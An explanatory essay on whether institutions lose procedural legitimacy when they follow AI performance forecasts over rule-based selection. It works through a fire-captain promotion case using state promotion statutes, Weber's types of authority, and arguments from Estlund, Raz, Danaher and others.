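# Does Deferring to AI Performance Predictions Undermine Procedural Legitimacy?

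## Selecting by rule and selecting by forecast

Procedural legitimacy is the legitimacy an institution gets from how it makes a decision, regardless of the result. Elections, civil-service examinations, seniority lists and statutory criteria for public contracts all depend on it. All are forms of rule-based selection, in which an institution publishes the criteria and steps before anyone knows who the candidates will be, then abides by the outcome. Machine learning has made it practical to select by performance forecast instead. An institution can train a model on past cases and use it to estimate how well a person, bid or policy would do if chosen. The rule and the forecast sometimes lead to different choices, and political theorists, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about what an institution loses, if anything, by following the forecast.

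Suppose a town fire department needs a new captain. By law, the post goes to the first candidate on a promotion list, which is ranked by examination mark and years of service. The town's fire commission, which makes the appointment, has an AI system that estimates how well each candidate would do as captain. The candidate ranked fourth has the best forecast.

The list in this example is close to real law. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Promotion lists*, a section of the state's Fire Department Promotion Act, a firefighter's place can depend on a written examination, seniority, "ascertained merit" (points for training and certificates) and a subjective evaluation such as an interview. The appointing authority must promote the person at the top unless it has reason to think that this person has shown substantial shortcomings at work or has committed misconduct since the list was posted.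 In that case it may promote only the second person, so it could not choose the fourth even if a forecast strongly favored them. It must put its reasons for skipping the top candidate in writing, and that candidate can dispute the choice through whatever grievance procedure is in force.

The *Final Fire Lieutenant Promotion List* (2023) from Calumet City, Illinois, is an example of such a list, with six names and five columns of points, none of which is a forecast. The top candidate has 80.15 points and the fourth has 73.15. The fourth has twice the top candidate's seniority points (20 against 10) but did much worse in the written examination (29.15 against 43.15). Without the seniority column, the fifth and sixth candidates would change places. According to the full statute in Justia's *Fire Department Promotion Act* (2010), the appointing authority in Illinois decides how much a year of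 service counts against a mark in the examination, subject to bargaining with the union.

Legislators differ in how strictly they require officials to follow the order of a list. Under the Louisiana State Legislature's *Certification and appointment*, fire and police departments must normally promote the most senior person on the list, but the Baton Rouge police may promote any of the five most senior people and the Broussard police any of the three most senior. The Baton Rouge police could therefore promote the fourth most senior person, if that person had a good forecast, without breaking a rule, but the Broussard police could not. Minnesota moved from a "rule of one" to a "rule of three" in 1959, and in *Kinney v. Retica* (1981) the state's supreme court held that the looser rule covered promotions as well as first appointments. The Massachusetts Legislature lets officials appoint someone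 other than the highest-ranked person if they immediately file a written statement of their reasons.

### How far an institution can lean on a forecast

Deference means choosing the candidate with the best forecast because of that forecast, when the rule would select someone else. The commission can use a forecast without deferring to it, so it helps to distinguish five degrees of reliance.

| Degree | What the commission does | Who becomes captain | Deference? |
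|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Reads the forecast, then follows the list | The first name | No |
| Screening | Uses the forecast to decide who may compete for a place on the list | The highest name among those left | Only if the screen removes the person the rule would have chosen |
| Presumption | Appoints the candidate with the best forecast unless it can give reasons against | Usually the fourth name | Yes, whenever the presumption stands |
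| Override | Keeps the list in force but sets it aside in this case | The fourth name | Yes |
| Replacement | Drops the list and fills posts by forecast | The fourth name | Depends on who made the change |

Only override is straightforward. Advice, for example, can become something stronger. A forecast might prompt the commission to search the first candidate's file, and nobody else's, for shortcomings. If the commission finds any, a law like the Illinois one allows it to pass that candidate over, and the written reasons need never mention the forecast.

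Screening by forecast can amount to deference even when every later step follows the list exactly. If the commission bars everyone with a poor forecast from the examination, it may well exclude the person who would have come first. Screening out only people who had no chance of coming first does not change the result, though those people could still object to losing the chance to try.

In Massachusetts, an official who departs from the list must give reasons. A presumption in favour of the forecast instead requires reasons from an official who wants to follow the list, and commissioners without the time or confidence to dispute the forecast will defer to it by default.

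Replacement is the hardest case to classify. If the commission starts ignoring the list every time, it is overriding the list habitually. If legislators repeal the list and enact a law that gives posts to the candidates with the best forecasts, the commissioners are applying the rule in force, and no other rule requires a different choice. There may also be a middle route. The Illinois statute allows departments to add their own promotion criteria if these are job-related and apply uniformly to everyone, so a department could try to add a forecast as one of them.

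### What kind of legitimacy is at stake

"Legitimacy" has two main uses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) calls normative and descriptive. Normative legitimacy is an institution's actual right to decide for others. For the fire commission, it is the right to put one firefighter in command of the others and to refuse the post to the rest. Philosophers disagree about what such a right consists of. John Rawls tied it to the justification of coercive power, and Joseph Raz to a right to rule that creates duties to obey. Perceived legitimacy, the descriptive kind, is people's belief that an institution has such a right. Surveys and experiments can measure only perceived legitimacy.

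Perceived legitimacy and actual legitimacy can differ in either direction. If the commission secretly follows the forecast and nobody finds out, perceived legitimacy is unaffected, but whether the commission had the right to do so is still an open question. Firefighters might also resent an appointment that was lawful and fair in every respect. Some theorists think this distinction is too sharp. The political theorist David Beetham argued that power is legitimate when people's own beliefs can justify it, which is different from people merely believing it legitimate. On that view, asking firefighters whether they consider the appointment legitimate would not be enough. One would have to ask what they think a fair promotion requires, and then whether the commission's choice meets that standard.

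Political scientists classify legitimacy by its source. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, took two sources from Abraham Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. Input legitimacy corresponds to government "by the people" and means that binding decisions should originate in the preferences of those they bind. Output legitimacy corresponds to government "for the people" and means that decisions should serve the common interest and solve problems that individuals cannot solve alone. Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, or governing "with the people", which concerns what happens between input and output. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, define it by the quality of the governing process, which they judge by accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness.

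The promotion case involves all three kinds of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from the elected legislators who passed the promotion law, and output legitimacy from a captain who handles fires well. The Illinois statute illustrates throughput legitimacy. It requires the authority to name the reading for the examination at least 90 days ahead, allows the union to send two impartial observers to watch the scoring, and lets every candidate review the answers that the examiners consider correct. Procedural legitimacy draws on input as well as throughput, since an election is also a procedure.

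Scholars often assume that input and output can offset each other, so that good results excuse thin participation and popular approval excuses bad results. Schmidt and Wood deny that throughput works this way. They argue that a scrupulous process cannot make up for bad results or for citizens having no say, whereas a flawed process can cast doubt on everything else. If they are right, a better captain does not undo the damage done by a promotion that looks rigged. But their claim is conceptual and was developed for the institutions of the European Union, and only measurement can show how much procedural damage a good result repairs in practice.

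In *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Christoph Engel (2026) describes a laboratory experiment that he and colleagues ran to test the force of input and output legitimacy. Participants earned money at a tedious task and were supposed to pay a 30% tax on it, which was donated to organisations on a list of ten. By default, chance picked the recipient, but participants could pay a small sum to move to a system in which their votes counted. The more influence a system gave them, the more they paid for it and the more tax they handed over. Although this behaviour is consistent with valuing input legitimacy, Engel and colleagues concluded that people wanted the vote mainly as a means of getting the money where they wanted it, since most participants believed, correctly, that others would vote for recipients they themselves found acceptable. The experiment involved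 small donations, so its result may not carry over to decisions such as promotions, where one colleague wins and another loses. Still, it is a reason not to take support for a procedure as proof that people value the procedure for its own sake.

### Weber's three types of authority

Most modern work on perceived legitimacy goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), he argued that self-interest and habit are too weak to hold a system of command together unless people also believe it is legitimate. He distinguished three grounds for that belief.

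Legal-rational authority rests on a belief that enacted rules are legal and that those who hold office under them have the right to give orders. People obey the impersonal order, and they obey an official only within the limits of the office. In the purest case, Weber wrote, officials get their posts through technical qualifications shown by an examination or a diploma, and promotion goes "according to seniority or to achievement, or both". The fire department's list closely fits this type. Weber also made promotion depend on the judgement of superiors, which leaves room for discretion, and he allowed that a group may adopt a legal rule purely because it is expedient.

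Traditional authority rests on a belief that certain customs are sacred and have always existed. People owe the chief obedience out of personal loyalty. Custom binds the chief in some matters and leaves the chief free to grant favours in others. A fire department would come close to this type if it made its longest-serving firefighter captain because it had always done so, with no statute requiring it.

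Charismatic authority rests on devotion to a leader whom followers regard as having exceptional powers. The leader calls people to serve, without appointments, careers or promotions. The leader's standing depends on proof of exceptional powers, so the authority is likely to disappear if the leader goes without success for long, and above all if the followers gain nothing.

Weber meant these as ideal types, sharply defined concepts that real institutions mix. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics, 2021) adds that later readers, not Weber, applied his name to traditional bureaucracy in general. His own model was an ideal type of the administration that legal rule requires. So the promotion list's fit with legal authority does not by itself show that the list is good, and none of the three types obviously describes obedience to a model's estimate.

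### Three kinds of automation

Computers have scored fire department exams for decades without raising doubts about the departments' legitimacy. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter in their textbook on fairness and machine learning, shows most clearly how a forecast differs. They begin by rejecting the common comparison between a model and a human mind. They point out that bureaucracies have usually made the most important decisions, such as those about hiring, credit and admissions, under formal rules meant to prevent arbitrariness.

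They distinguish two senses of arbitrariness, which they take from the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman. A decision can be arbitrary because officials apply their criteria inconsistently, or because the criteria have no good reason behind them, as when a coach consistently picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. A promotion list protects strongly against inconsistency, but whether it is arbitrary in the second sense depends on why it includes seniority.

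Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan then separate three things that people call automation.

*Coding an existing rule* means translating a rule that people have already made into software. The fire commission's program adds up the points and prints the list. Programmers can fill gaps in a vague policy with their own choices, and software can leave no room for facts that nobody foresaw. In one system for assessing care needs, an assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems, because the person was an amputee. But when the program's result conflicts with the promotion law, the program is wrong by the law's own standard, and anyone with the marks can prove it by adding up the points by hand.

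*Imitating past human judgement.* A model can learn to reproduce decisions that people used to make informally, as when schools train software on essays that teachers have graded. The commission could likewise train a model on the interview scores that past panels gave. The model might copy the panels' prejudices, or reach similar scores for bad reasons, as an essay grader does if it rewards sophisticated vocabulary. These are serious faults, but the model only replaces a panel member. Its score counts towards the total as a human score would, and the candidate ranked first still gets the post.

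In what the authors call predictive optimisation, an algorithm learns a rule that predicts an outcome. The commission chooses a target, say the average performance rating in a captain's first three years. The algorithm then searches the records of past captains for whatever predicts that target, and sets the weights to make the prediction as accurate as possible. People may debate the target, but nobody debates how much a year of service should count.

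Only predictive optimisation produces the clash in the promotion case, because only it uses a standard for the best candidate that is independent of the list. Such a standard can ignore legislators' choices. The Illinois statute gave eligible veterans extra points and barred fitness tests and medical evaluations from the promotion process. A model trained to predict ratings would give weight to military service only if service predicted ratings, and would use sickness records if they improved its predictions. It could not weigh gratitude to veterans against performance unless someone built gratitude into the target.

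The authors see gains as well as losses in this. Deliberation lets people combine several aims in one rule, but it can also produce rules that miss their own purpose, or whose purpose nobody can reconstruct. The authors cite Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang's study of American housing assistance, in which housing authorities put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rents and rarely stated the reason. Choosing a prediction target at least makes people state their aim, and they can check how accurate the predictions are. But the target may be less objective than it looks. If the commission trains its model on performance ratings, the model predicts who would get the best ratings from superiors, which may not be who would do the job best. Its forecasts therefore still depend on human judgement. This is one of several objections that concern how well predictive optimisation can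 work at all.

### Where the positions divide

Some hold that deference undermines legitimacy because people accept the commission's decisions as applications of enacted rules, and a commission that follows a forecast instead of the rule loses that basis for acceptance. Others hold that better results justify deference, because the commission exists to protect the town from fire and owes the town the captain who would do that best. A third group holds that deference is wrong when the commission sets a rule aside without authority, which lawmakers can prevent by writing the forecast into the rule beforehand.

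They disagree on four questions that evidence can help answer. The first is how well anyone can predict performance in a post from the records available beforehand. If predictions are poor, the argument from results fails regardless of legitimacy. The second is how citizens responded to technocratic cabinets, which are governments led or largely staffed by ministers chosen for expertise who are not party politicians. The third is whether people think a decision is less fair when an algorithm makes it than when an official does. The fourth is what happened where officials have already used predictions to help select people.

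## The argument that deference undermines legitimacy

According to the case against deference, if the commission passed over three people to appoint the one with the best AI forecast, the firefighters who must take orders from the new captain have lost their reason to treat those orders as binding. One version of this argument draws on Weber's account of legal authority. Another comes from philosophers who reject rule by experts, and it does not depend on what the firefighters believe.

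### Weber's argument, applied to the promotion list

Weber wrote nothing about forecasts, so the argument is a reconstruction. It has three steps.

1. Under legal authority, people obey an official only as the holder of an office, and what they obey is "the law".
2. The promotion law lays down how a person becomes captain. The fourth candidate did not become captain in that way.
3. The firefighters therefore have no legal-rational ground for obeying this captain.

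The first step comes from Weber, and the second describes an override. The third does not quite follow. Firefighters owe obedience to the legal order as a whole, which normally requires them to obey whoever the commission has appointed until a higher body reverses the appointment. Weber counts a right of appeal and complaint among the basic features of legal authority, and that right would have little point if one wrong decision ended everyone's duty to obey.

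The commission is in a worse position than the captain. For Weber, every administrative body has "a specified sphere of competence", and this commission's does not include choosing the fourth name. Firefighters who accept the captain may still conclude that the commission no longer applies the law to them, and may doubt its next decision about discipline or pay.

Weber also noticed that an official's legal right to a post can benefit other people. When judges and other officials have such rights, he wrote, the usual purpose is to keep them independent and guided only by the relevant norms. A captain who came first on the list owes the post to no one, but one promoted on a forecast of superiors' ratings has some reason to keep superiors happy, particularly if the next promotion will depend on another forecast.

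All this concerns perceived legitimacy. Weber treats legitimacy "only as the probability" that people will hold the relevant attitudes and act on them, and he accepts that people often submit out of self-interest or because they have no alternative. Firefighters inside a burning building will follow their captain whatever they think of the promotion. Weber's theory predicts that belief will weaken, which might lead to grievances or resignations long before anyone disobeys an order. It predicts nothing if the firefighters never learn about the forecast. The further claim that the commission acted without right requires a moral premise, which Weber, writing as a sociologist, does not offer.

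Weber does suggest whose belief would weaken. He says formalism suits people who want security for their own position, since otherwise "the door would be open to arbitrariness". But officials also tend to pursue the welfare of the people under their authority, and people with no such position to protect support this. Firefighters near the top of the list belong to the first group and most residents of the town to the second, so the same appointment could lower the commission's standing among firefighters and raise it among other residents. Weber adds that officials usually pursue welfare by making more formal rules, which is very different from ignoring existing ones.

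### Whether the captain's authority lasts only as long as the results

Without the legal ground, expected performance is the only reason left for having this captain rather than another. Weber's charismatic leader is in a similar position. His most vivid example is the Chinese emperor, who might have to do public penance or even abdicate after a drought, flood or defeat, because people took these as signs that he lacked the necessary virtue. By analogy, a captain who owes the post to a forecast would have authority only as long as the firefighting went well.

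The analogy is loose, though, since nobody feels devotion to a colleague because of a score. Weber's discussion of succession fits the case better. When a charismatic leader disappears, followers sometimes choose the next one by oracles, lots or some other technique, and the new leader's legitimacy then depends on the legitimacy of the technique. The captain's authority would likewise depend on what firefighters think of the forecasting system. One bad year need not destroy that authority, since even a good forecast is often wrong about an individual. A run of bad captains might, and it would damage the authority of every captain the system had picked, including the good ones.

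Weber also discusses successors named by a leader's close followers. The followers are trying to identify the one right person, so a mistaken choice is a wrong that calls for expiation. Over time, however, people come to accept the successor because the proper formalities, such as a coronation, took place. Similarly, after twenty years of forecasting, firefighters might accept their captains because that is how the department appoints captains, and the captains' authority would no longer depend on results. So the inference that authority based on a forecast is fragile holds best when forecasting is new, or when the commission uses it to override a list that everyone else still regards as in force.

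Forecasts also make appointments unstable, independently of charisma, because estimates change as data come in. If a forecast was a good enough reason to set aside the list this year, a new forecast that favours somebody else next year looks like an equally good reason to replace the captain. The commission can prevent this by giving the captain a fixed tenure, but then it relies on a rule to protect the appointment from the reasoning that produced it. When a captain is appointed for coming first on the list, the marks settle the question and later estimates do not reopen it.

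### Technical qualification as a prediction

Weber's account of the official poses a problem for this argument. The Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics summarises appointment in his model as based on qualification and performance, and Weber himself describes bureaucratic administration as "the exercise of control on the basis of knowledge". Examining firefighters on hydraulics makes sense only if those with better marks are expected to do the job better. An examination is therefore already a prediction, which legislators have written into a rule. A supporter of deference can say that an AI forecast makes the same kind of prediction more accurately.

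That reply shows that the objection cannot be to prediction itself. But Weber's official must have "demonstrated an adequate technical training", and a candidate does that in an examination by producing their own result under conditions announced in advance. A forecast is instead inferred from how other people with similar records turned out. The first candidate can raise an examination mark by working through the reading list, but may have no way of raising an estimate that depends on the careers of past captains.

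An examination mark also keeps its legal force when it predicts badly, because the law has turned a prediction into a rule. If researchers showed that marks had almost no correlation with later performance, legislators would have a good reason to change the law, but the candidate with the highest mark would still have a right to the post under the law as it stood, whereas a forecast that predicts badly gives nobody a right to anything. The Weberian objection should therefore be that changing the grounds of selection after candidates have competed damages legal authority, whatever the new grounds are. A commission would do the same damage if it secretly went by seniority when the law required it to choose the candidate with the best examination mark.

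The objection also has less force where the law leaves more to discretion. A superior who is free to judge, as in Weber's purest type of legal authority, can consult a forecast first without contradicting any fixed result. Deference is a problem for legal authority only where legislators have removed most of that discretion, as they did in Illinois.

### Which kind of arbitrariness a forecast commits

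Weber expected formal rules to prevent arbitrariness, so it matters whether relying on a forecast introduces it. Creel and Hellman's two senses of arbitrariness, inconsistency and the lack of a good reason, provide two tests. If the commission's model were perfectly consistent and nobody could explain its results, it would pass the first test but might fail the second.

A procedure can be inconsistent even if it uses a consistent model. The model gives the same score to the same record every time, which no interview panel can promise. But the test of consistency that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe also asks whether officials fixed the rules in advance and applied them correctly. They say this matters because similar people should get similar results unless there is a reason to treat them differently, and because people plan their lives around the systems they have to get through. A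 firefighter who spent a year preparing for the examination planned around the list, and an override defeats that plan even if the model is flawless. If the commission overrides the list for some vacancies but not others, or if a supplier retrains the model between vacancies, two people with identical records may get different results because they applied in different years.

A criterion passes the test of good reasons if it helps the decision maker reach its goal, which the track coach's sneaker rule does not do. A forecast passes if it predicts performance, even if no one can explain it, so whether deference undermines legitimacy depends mostly on how well performance can be predicted.

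By this test, the coach's sneaker-colour criterion would stop being arbitrary if colour did predict race times, perhaps because the best-funded clubs happened to issue red sneakers. The criterion would then help to win meets, but a fast runner in blue sneakers would still have a complaint. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan offer a separate ground for that complaint. They argue that when the stakes are high enough, decision makers owe people some justification of their scheme, out of respect for the interests affected. They also cite the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who argues that institutions require reasons from human officials precisely because people are inscrutable and prone to bias. So the familiar defence that "humans are black boxes too" does not justify leaving a model unexplained. The commission can show that the people its model rates highly do better on average, but it cannot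 tell the first candidate what counted against them. An unexplained forecast can therefore deny someone the justification they are due even if it is not arbitrary in either of Creel and Hellman's senses.

Whether any of this bears on legitimacy is open to dispute. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) lists Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's book among the works that use the idea of legitimacy to criticise automated decisions, and complains that this literature mostly ignores the political philosophy of legitimacy and conflates different standards for judging power. The complaint has some force here, because a body can have the right to decide and still decide arbitrarily, or reason well without having that right. Arbitrariness shows that the commission treated a candidate badly, but showing that it had no right to decide as it did takes a different kind of argument.

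### Expertise and the right to rule

The philosopher David Estlund argues against epistocracy, or rule by those most likely to make correct decisions. In *Return of the Philosopher King?*, Jason Brennan sets out the three tenets that Estlund finds in typical defences of epistocracy. Each tenet has a counterpart in the promotion case.

| Tenet | What it holds | Counterpart in the promotion case |
|---|---|---|
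| Truth | At least some political questions have correct answers | There is a fact about who would do best as captain |
| Knowledge | Some citizens know more of these answers, or find them more reliably | The model identifies that person more reliably than the list does |
| Authority | Greater knowledge justifies giving those citizens political authority over the rest | The commission may therefore appoint whoever the model favours |

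Estlund accepts the first two and rejects the third, calling the step from knowledge to power the "expert/boss fallacy". In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Brennan, who defends epistocracy, agrees on this point. His sister-in-law, a dietitian, knows better than he does what he should eat, but she has no right to force a diet on him.

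The fallacy can occur twice in the promotion case. Even if the commission's model is good at picking captains, it doesn't follow that the commission may set the list aside. Nor does it follow that the fourth candidate may command the others because this person would be good at it.

The objection is strongest outside the fire station. Estlund points out that most people never consented to the government that rules them, so political authority needs some other basis, and expertise is a tempting one. Firefighters did agree to take orders when they joined. But they joined a department with a promotion law, so their agreement does not obviously extend to captains promoted in spite of it. If officials replaced the winner of an election with a candidate who had a better forecast, they could not appeal even to that limited consent.

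Estlund holds that political authority must be acceptable to the people under it. As Christopher Jay explains, this condition rules out epistocracy even if the wise would decide better. According to Lippert-Rasmussen's *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), this is because qualified people could never agree on who the wise are. Thomas Mulligan replies that such an objection would also defeat democracy and every other plausible arrangement, and that the approach needs a better account of which objections count as reasonable. Promotions raise the same difficulty. If any reasonable objection were enough to defeat a procedure, a fire department could never appoint a captain, because a young firefighter can reasonably object to points for seniority and an older one to a heavily weighted written exam.

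Brennan replies by replacing the authority tenet with a weaker principle, the anti-authority tenet. It holds that people who are ignorant, incompetent or morally unreasonable about politics should not have power over others, because innocent people need protection from them. It does not require showing that experts should be in charge. This principle helps the defender of deference less than it may seem to. It would let the commission refuse a first candidate who was likely to get people killed, much as the Illinois statute lets an authority pass over someone with substantial shortcomings, but not pass over a competent first candidate merely because the fourth was better.

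*Authority and Expertise* makes a different objection, which it calls the non-compensation argument. An expert's directives have authority over people only if following them makes up for the difficulty of judging the matter themselves, a condition close to Joseph Raz's theory of authority. If people find it no easier to work out what the expert requires, they gain nothing by obeying. In a divided society, citizens who have reason to obey an expert will not all have reason to obey the same one, so no expert has authority over everybody. The first problem does not apply to a forecast, because anyone can read a ranking, but the second may. If the union commissioned its own model and that model favoured the second candidate, firefighters and commissioners would each have a forecast to follow, and the department would still need a rule to decide between them.

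In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, Estlund (2019) explores the idea that people have a right against "asymmetrical subjection", meaning subjection to a legal power that they do not hold in return. Democracy still subjects people to the will of others, but the subjection is mutual because each voter has the same power over the rest as they have over that voter. Estlund compares this right with the right against paternalism, which has an exception. Adults may override a young child's choices because the child falls below some threshold of competence and interference prevents serious mistakes. Choosing better than the other person would is not enough to justify interference. Estlund asks whether a large enough gap in competence could similarly override the right to an equal say. He does not concede that it could, but he insists that defenders of democracy have to answer the challenge.

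Applied to selection, the comparison implies that a forecast that picks better captains than the list would not justify setting the list aside if the list already produced competent ones. The case for setting it aside would be much stronger if it regularly produced dangerous captains. The objection therefore depends partly on evidence about how badly the rule performs, whereas an absolute right to rule-based selection would not.

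### Rule by an AI that decides better than people

The usual objections to epistocracy concern human rulers. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) divides them into two groups. Instrumental objections hold that epistocracy would have worse consequences, for example by increasing inequality or neglecting the public good. Non-instrumental objections hold that it is wrong whatever its consequences, for example because it imposes values on people or dominates them. If an AI decided better than people, the instrumental objections would no longer apply. Some of the non-instrumental ones might not either. Estlund's definition of symmetrical subjection compares the legal powers that people have over one another, so if every citizen were equally subject to a machine, no citizen would have gained power over any other. This assumes that nobody controls the machine,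 but in a real town somebody picks the supplier, the training records and the prediction target.

Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, defines AI epistocracy as rule by an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, individually or collectively. He argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to it. But his Collective Moral Achievement Objection holds that every form of epistocracy has a deeper flaw, which the AI case exposes: it does not give a people, as opposed to individuals, an adequate opportunity to build up a record of meaningful moral achievement. Making the AI more accurate would not answer this objection, because it would not give a people more to achieve for itself.

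The Illinois law's extra points for veterans are a modest example of what a people might lose. Legislators chose to honour military service, possibly accepting somewhat lower performance, and the state's citizens and their representatives deserve any credit or blame for that choice. Deferring to a model trained only to predict ratings could undo it without anyone having argued against it.

Still, the objection concerns government as a whole, and one captain's promotion seems unlikely to deprive a people of its moral record. "Adequate opportunity" is a matter of degree, so the objection gains force only as forecasts take over more decisions, or more important ones. It also has to account for harm to individuals. If the better captain would have saved a family that the captain from the list did not, the family may reasonably ask why it should have suffered that loss for the sake of the town's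 moral achievement. A people may also achieve something by choosing an AI's goals well and checking its work. Donahue's argument leaves the most room for deference in narrow technical choices and the least in elections and lawmaking.

### Decisions that nobody can explain

The last argument concerns opacity. The philosopher John Danaher argued that rule by algorithm, which he calls "algocracy", is illegitimate. In outline, a public decision procedure is legitimate only if the people it governs can understand it and take part in it, and a government that relies on complex algorithms shuts its citizens out because they cannot follow how the algorithms reach their results. Seth Lazar defends a similar requirement for power in general. He argues that, with rare exceptions, the powerful act legitimately only if they can adequately explain their decisions to the people on whose behalf, or by whose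 licence, they act. In the promotion case, these people include the residents of the town and the legislators who wrote the law.

Weber's account of expertise helps explain why opacity shifts power as well as hiding reasons. He thought that a trained permanent official would usually get his way against a non-specialist cabinet minister, and that officials add to their power by keeping what they know secret. A commission with a model it cannot question is in the minister's position. Weber also called bureaucratic authority rational because it follows "intellectually analysable rules". An opaque model always applies a rule, but nobody can analyse that rule, so the model only partly fits his description of legal authority.

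*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that legitimacy rests on conditional authorisation, such as election, within a community of relative equals. Nobody would be qualified to resist a superintelligent system's judgement, so authorising it would in practice be unconditional, and deference to legitimate authority would become blind. People would also lose some of the basis of their self-respect, which depends on seeing themselves as a source of valid claims. The paper accepts AI as a tool for helping a public understand its own views, but objects to making the AI's results binding. A fire department's forecast is far from superintelligent, but commissioners with no grounds for disputing it are already in a weak version of this position.

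Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, thinks that Danaher's argument oversimplifies. He argues that opacity delegitimises a government only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of rulers' obligations to the public. Human rulers have those obligations, but an algorithm does not seem to, at least not in the relevant sense, so the standards that condemn a secretive minister do not apply with the same force to an algorithmic decision maker. Volkov concludes that those who think rule by algorithm is illegitimate need a new basis for saying so, not that such rule is legitimate.

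Volkov's reply weakens the case against a system that has replaced officials entirely. It does much less to defend deference, because the officials are still in place and still have their obligations. If a commission in Illinois followed a model it could not explain, the only written reason it could give would be that another candidate had a higher score, and whoever heard the first candidate's grievance would have nothing else to examine. On Volkov's account, opacity would delegitimise that decision. His argument also implies, awkwardly, that the fewer human officials a government keeps, the fewer obligations its opacity can violate. One way to avoid this would be to hold whoever installed the system to the obligations of the officials it replaced.

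## The argument that better results justify deference

People who defend deference start from the fact that a town relies on its fire commission for good captains. A family trapped on the third floor does not care whether the officer outside came first in the examination. If the commission has good grounds to think that the fourth candidate would command better than the first, then on this view it fails the town by appointing the first. The defender still has to answer Estlund's question about what makes the expert boss by explaining how being right about captains could create a claim to be followed. Joseph Raz's theory of authority is the best-known attempt to do so.

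### Raz's test and the promotion list

Raz's service conception holds that authorities exist to help people do what they already have reason to do. Its central claim is the normal justification thesis, which *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* (Hershovitz 2003) sets out in full. According to the thesis, the normal way to establish that one person has authority over another is to show that the other "is likely better to comply with the reasons which apply to him" by treating the first person's directives as binding than by working from those reasons unaided. The directive itself does not count among those reasons, because otherwise every order would justify itself.

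Hershovitz explains the thesis with doctors. Andy is ill and knows nothing about medicine, so he will probably take the right drug if he does what his doctor, Eboo, tells him. Eboo therefore has authority over Andy about drugs. Dave is also ill, but he is a doctor, and his mother, who likes to dispense folk remedies, has no such authority over him. Eboo might have authority over Dave even if Dave knows slightly more than Eboo, because Dave's worry about his own illness could bias his judgement. So the same adviser can have authority over one person and not another.

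The commission may be in Andy's position. It has reasons to protect residents and crews, treat candidates fairly and obey the law. If it would act on those reasons better by treating the forecast as binding than by relying on its own judgement, the forecast has the same kind of claim to the commission's deference that Eboo has to Andy's.

But the commission is following a list produced by a formula rather than relying on its own judgement. Even strong evidence that people judge candidates badly counts against interview panels but does little to show that the forecast is better than adding up marks. The promotion law may also pass Raz's test. Commissioners inclined to favour friends might act better on the reasons that apply to them by always obeying the law than by deciding case by case when to break it. Raz's thesis therefore supports an override only if the commission can reliably tell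 which cases deserve one.

Raz does give the defender a good reason to prefer deferring to a forecast over treating it as advice. On his view, an authority's directive is supposed to replace the reasons behind it, much as a court's judgment replaces the parties' claims. If the commission added its own impression of a candidate's experience to a forecast that already used the experience records, it would count experience twice. But a directive can replace only the reasons that the authority has taken into account, and Raz holds that directives should rest on the reasons that already apply to the people they bind. A model trained to predict performance ratings does not account for fairness to the first candidate.

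In an example from *Authority and Expertise*, a passenger on a plane has a heart attack, and a doctor who cannot perform the resuscitation directs another passenger through it. The second passenger must do as the doctor says, but only because that passenger already has a duty to help save the life, and the doctor needs no special insight into that duty. A forecast could likewise settle who would get the best ratings without settling whether the commission should appoint that person.

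Raz also limits the thesis with what commentators call the independence condition: authority does not extend to matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. A government that chose people's careers for them would act illegitimately even if it chose better than they did. Voters choosing a mayor have a fair claim to this protection, but a commission filling a post on the town's behalf has a much weaker one, because its members have no personal stake in making the choice themselves.

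### Whether the commission can know that the forecast is better

A patient gains from obeying doctors only if he can tell doctors from quacks. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz made this a condition of authority: "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects". According to Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, the condition seems to have two parts. The subject must believe that the authority qualifies, and an inquiry suited to the importance of the matter must be able to confirm that belief, though the subject need not have carried it out.

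Raz's condition does not require anyone to understand how an authority reaches its conclusions, though it may seem to rule out a model that few people can check. Raz compares following an authority with using technical devices, and says that people who do either remain self-reliant because they use their own judgement in deciding to do so. People trust thermometers without knowing any physics because they can compare one with another. The commission could likewise compare old forecasts with how captains later performed.

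A small town would struggle to do this. If it promotes a captain every two years, it will need forty years to collect twenty cases, and it will never find out how the people it passed over would have done. It has to trust the supplier's figures or other departments' records, so it needs to know whether those are reliable.

The non-compensation argument in *Authority and Expertise* makes this requirement comparative, because people must identify the expert reliably enough to make up for the expert's own mistakes. Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that a good model picks a capable captain 70% of the time, a bad model 40% of the time and the list 50% of the time. If *p* is the chance that the commission has bought a good model, deferring beats the list when

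0.7*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) > 0.5

which means that *p* must exceed one third. If the list picks a capable captain 60% of the time, *p* must exceed two thirds. The better the existing rule, the surer the commission has to be about its supplier.

Even careful commissioners may not be able to satisfy Raz's condition. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, gives three reasons for doubt. Raz's test may give people reason to act as if an authority were legitimate without giving them reason to believe that it is. They may have no common scale on which to compare acting correctly with deciding for themselves. And the correct action can itself be vague. This last problem looks the most serious for promotions. A captain who takes fewer risks may save more firefighters but fewer residents, and a commission that has not decided how to weigh the two cannot tell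 whether a forecast has improved its choices.

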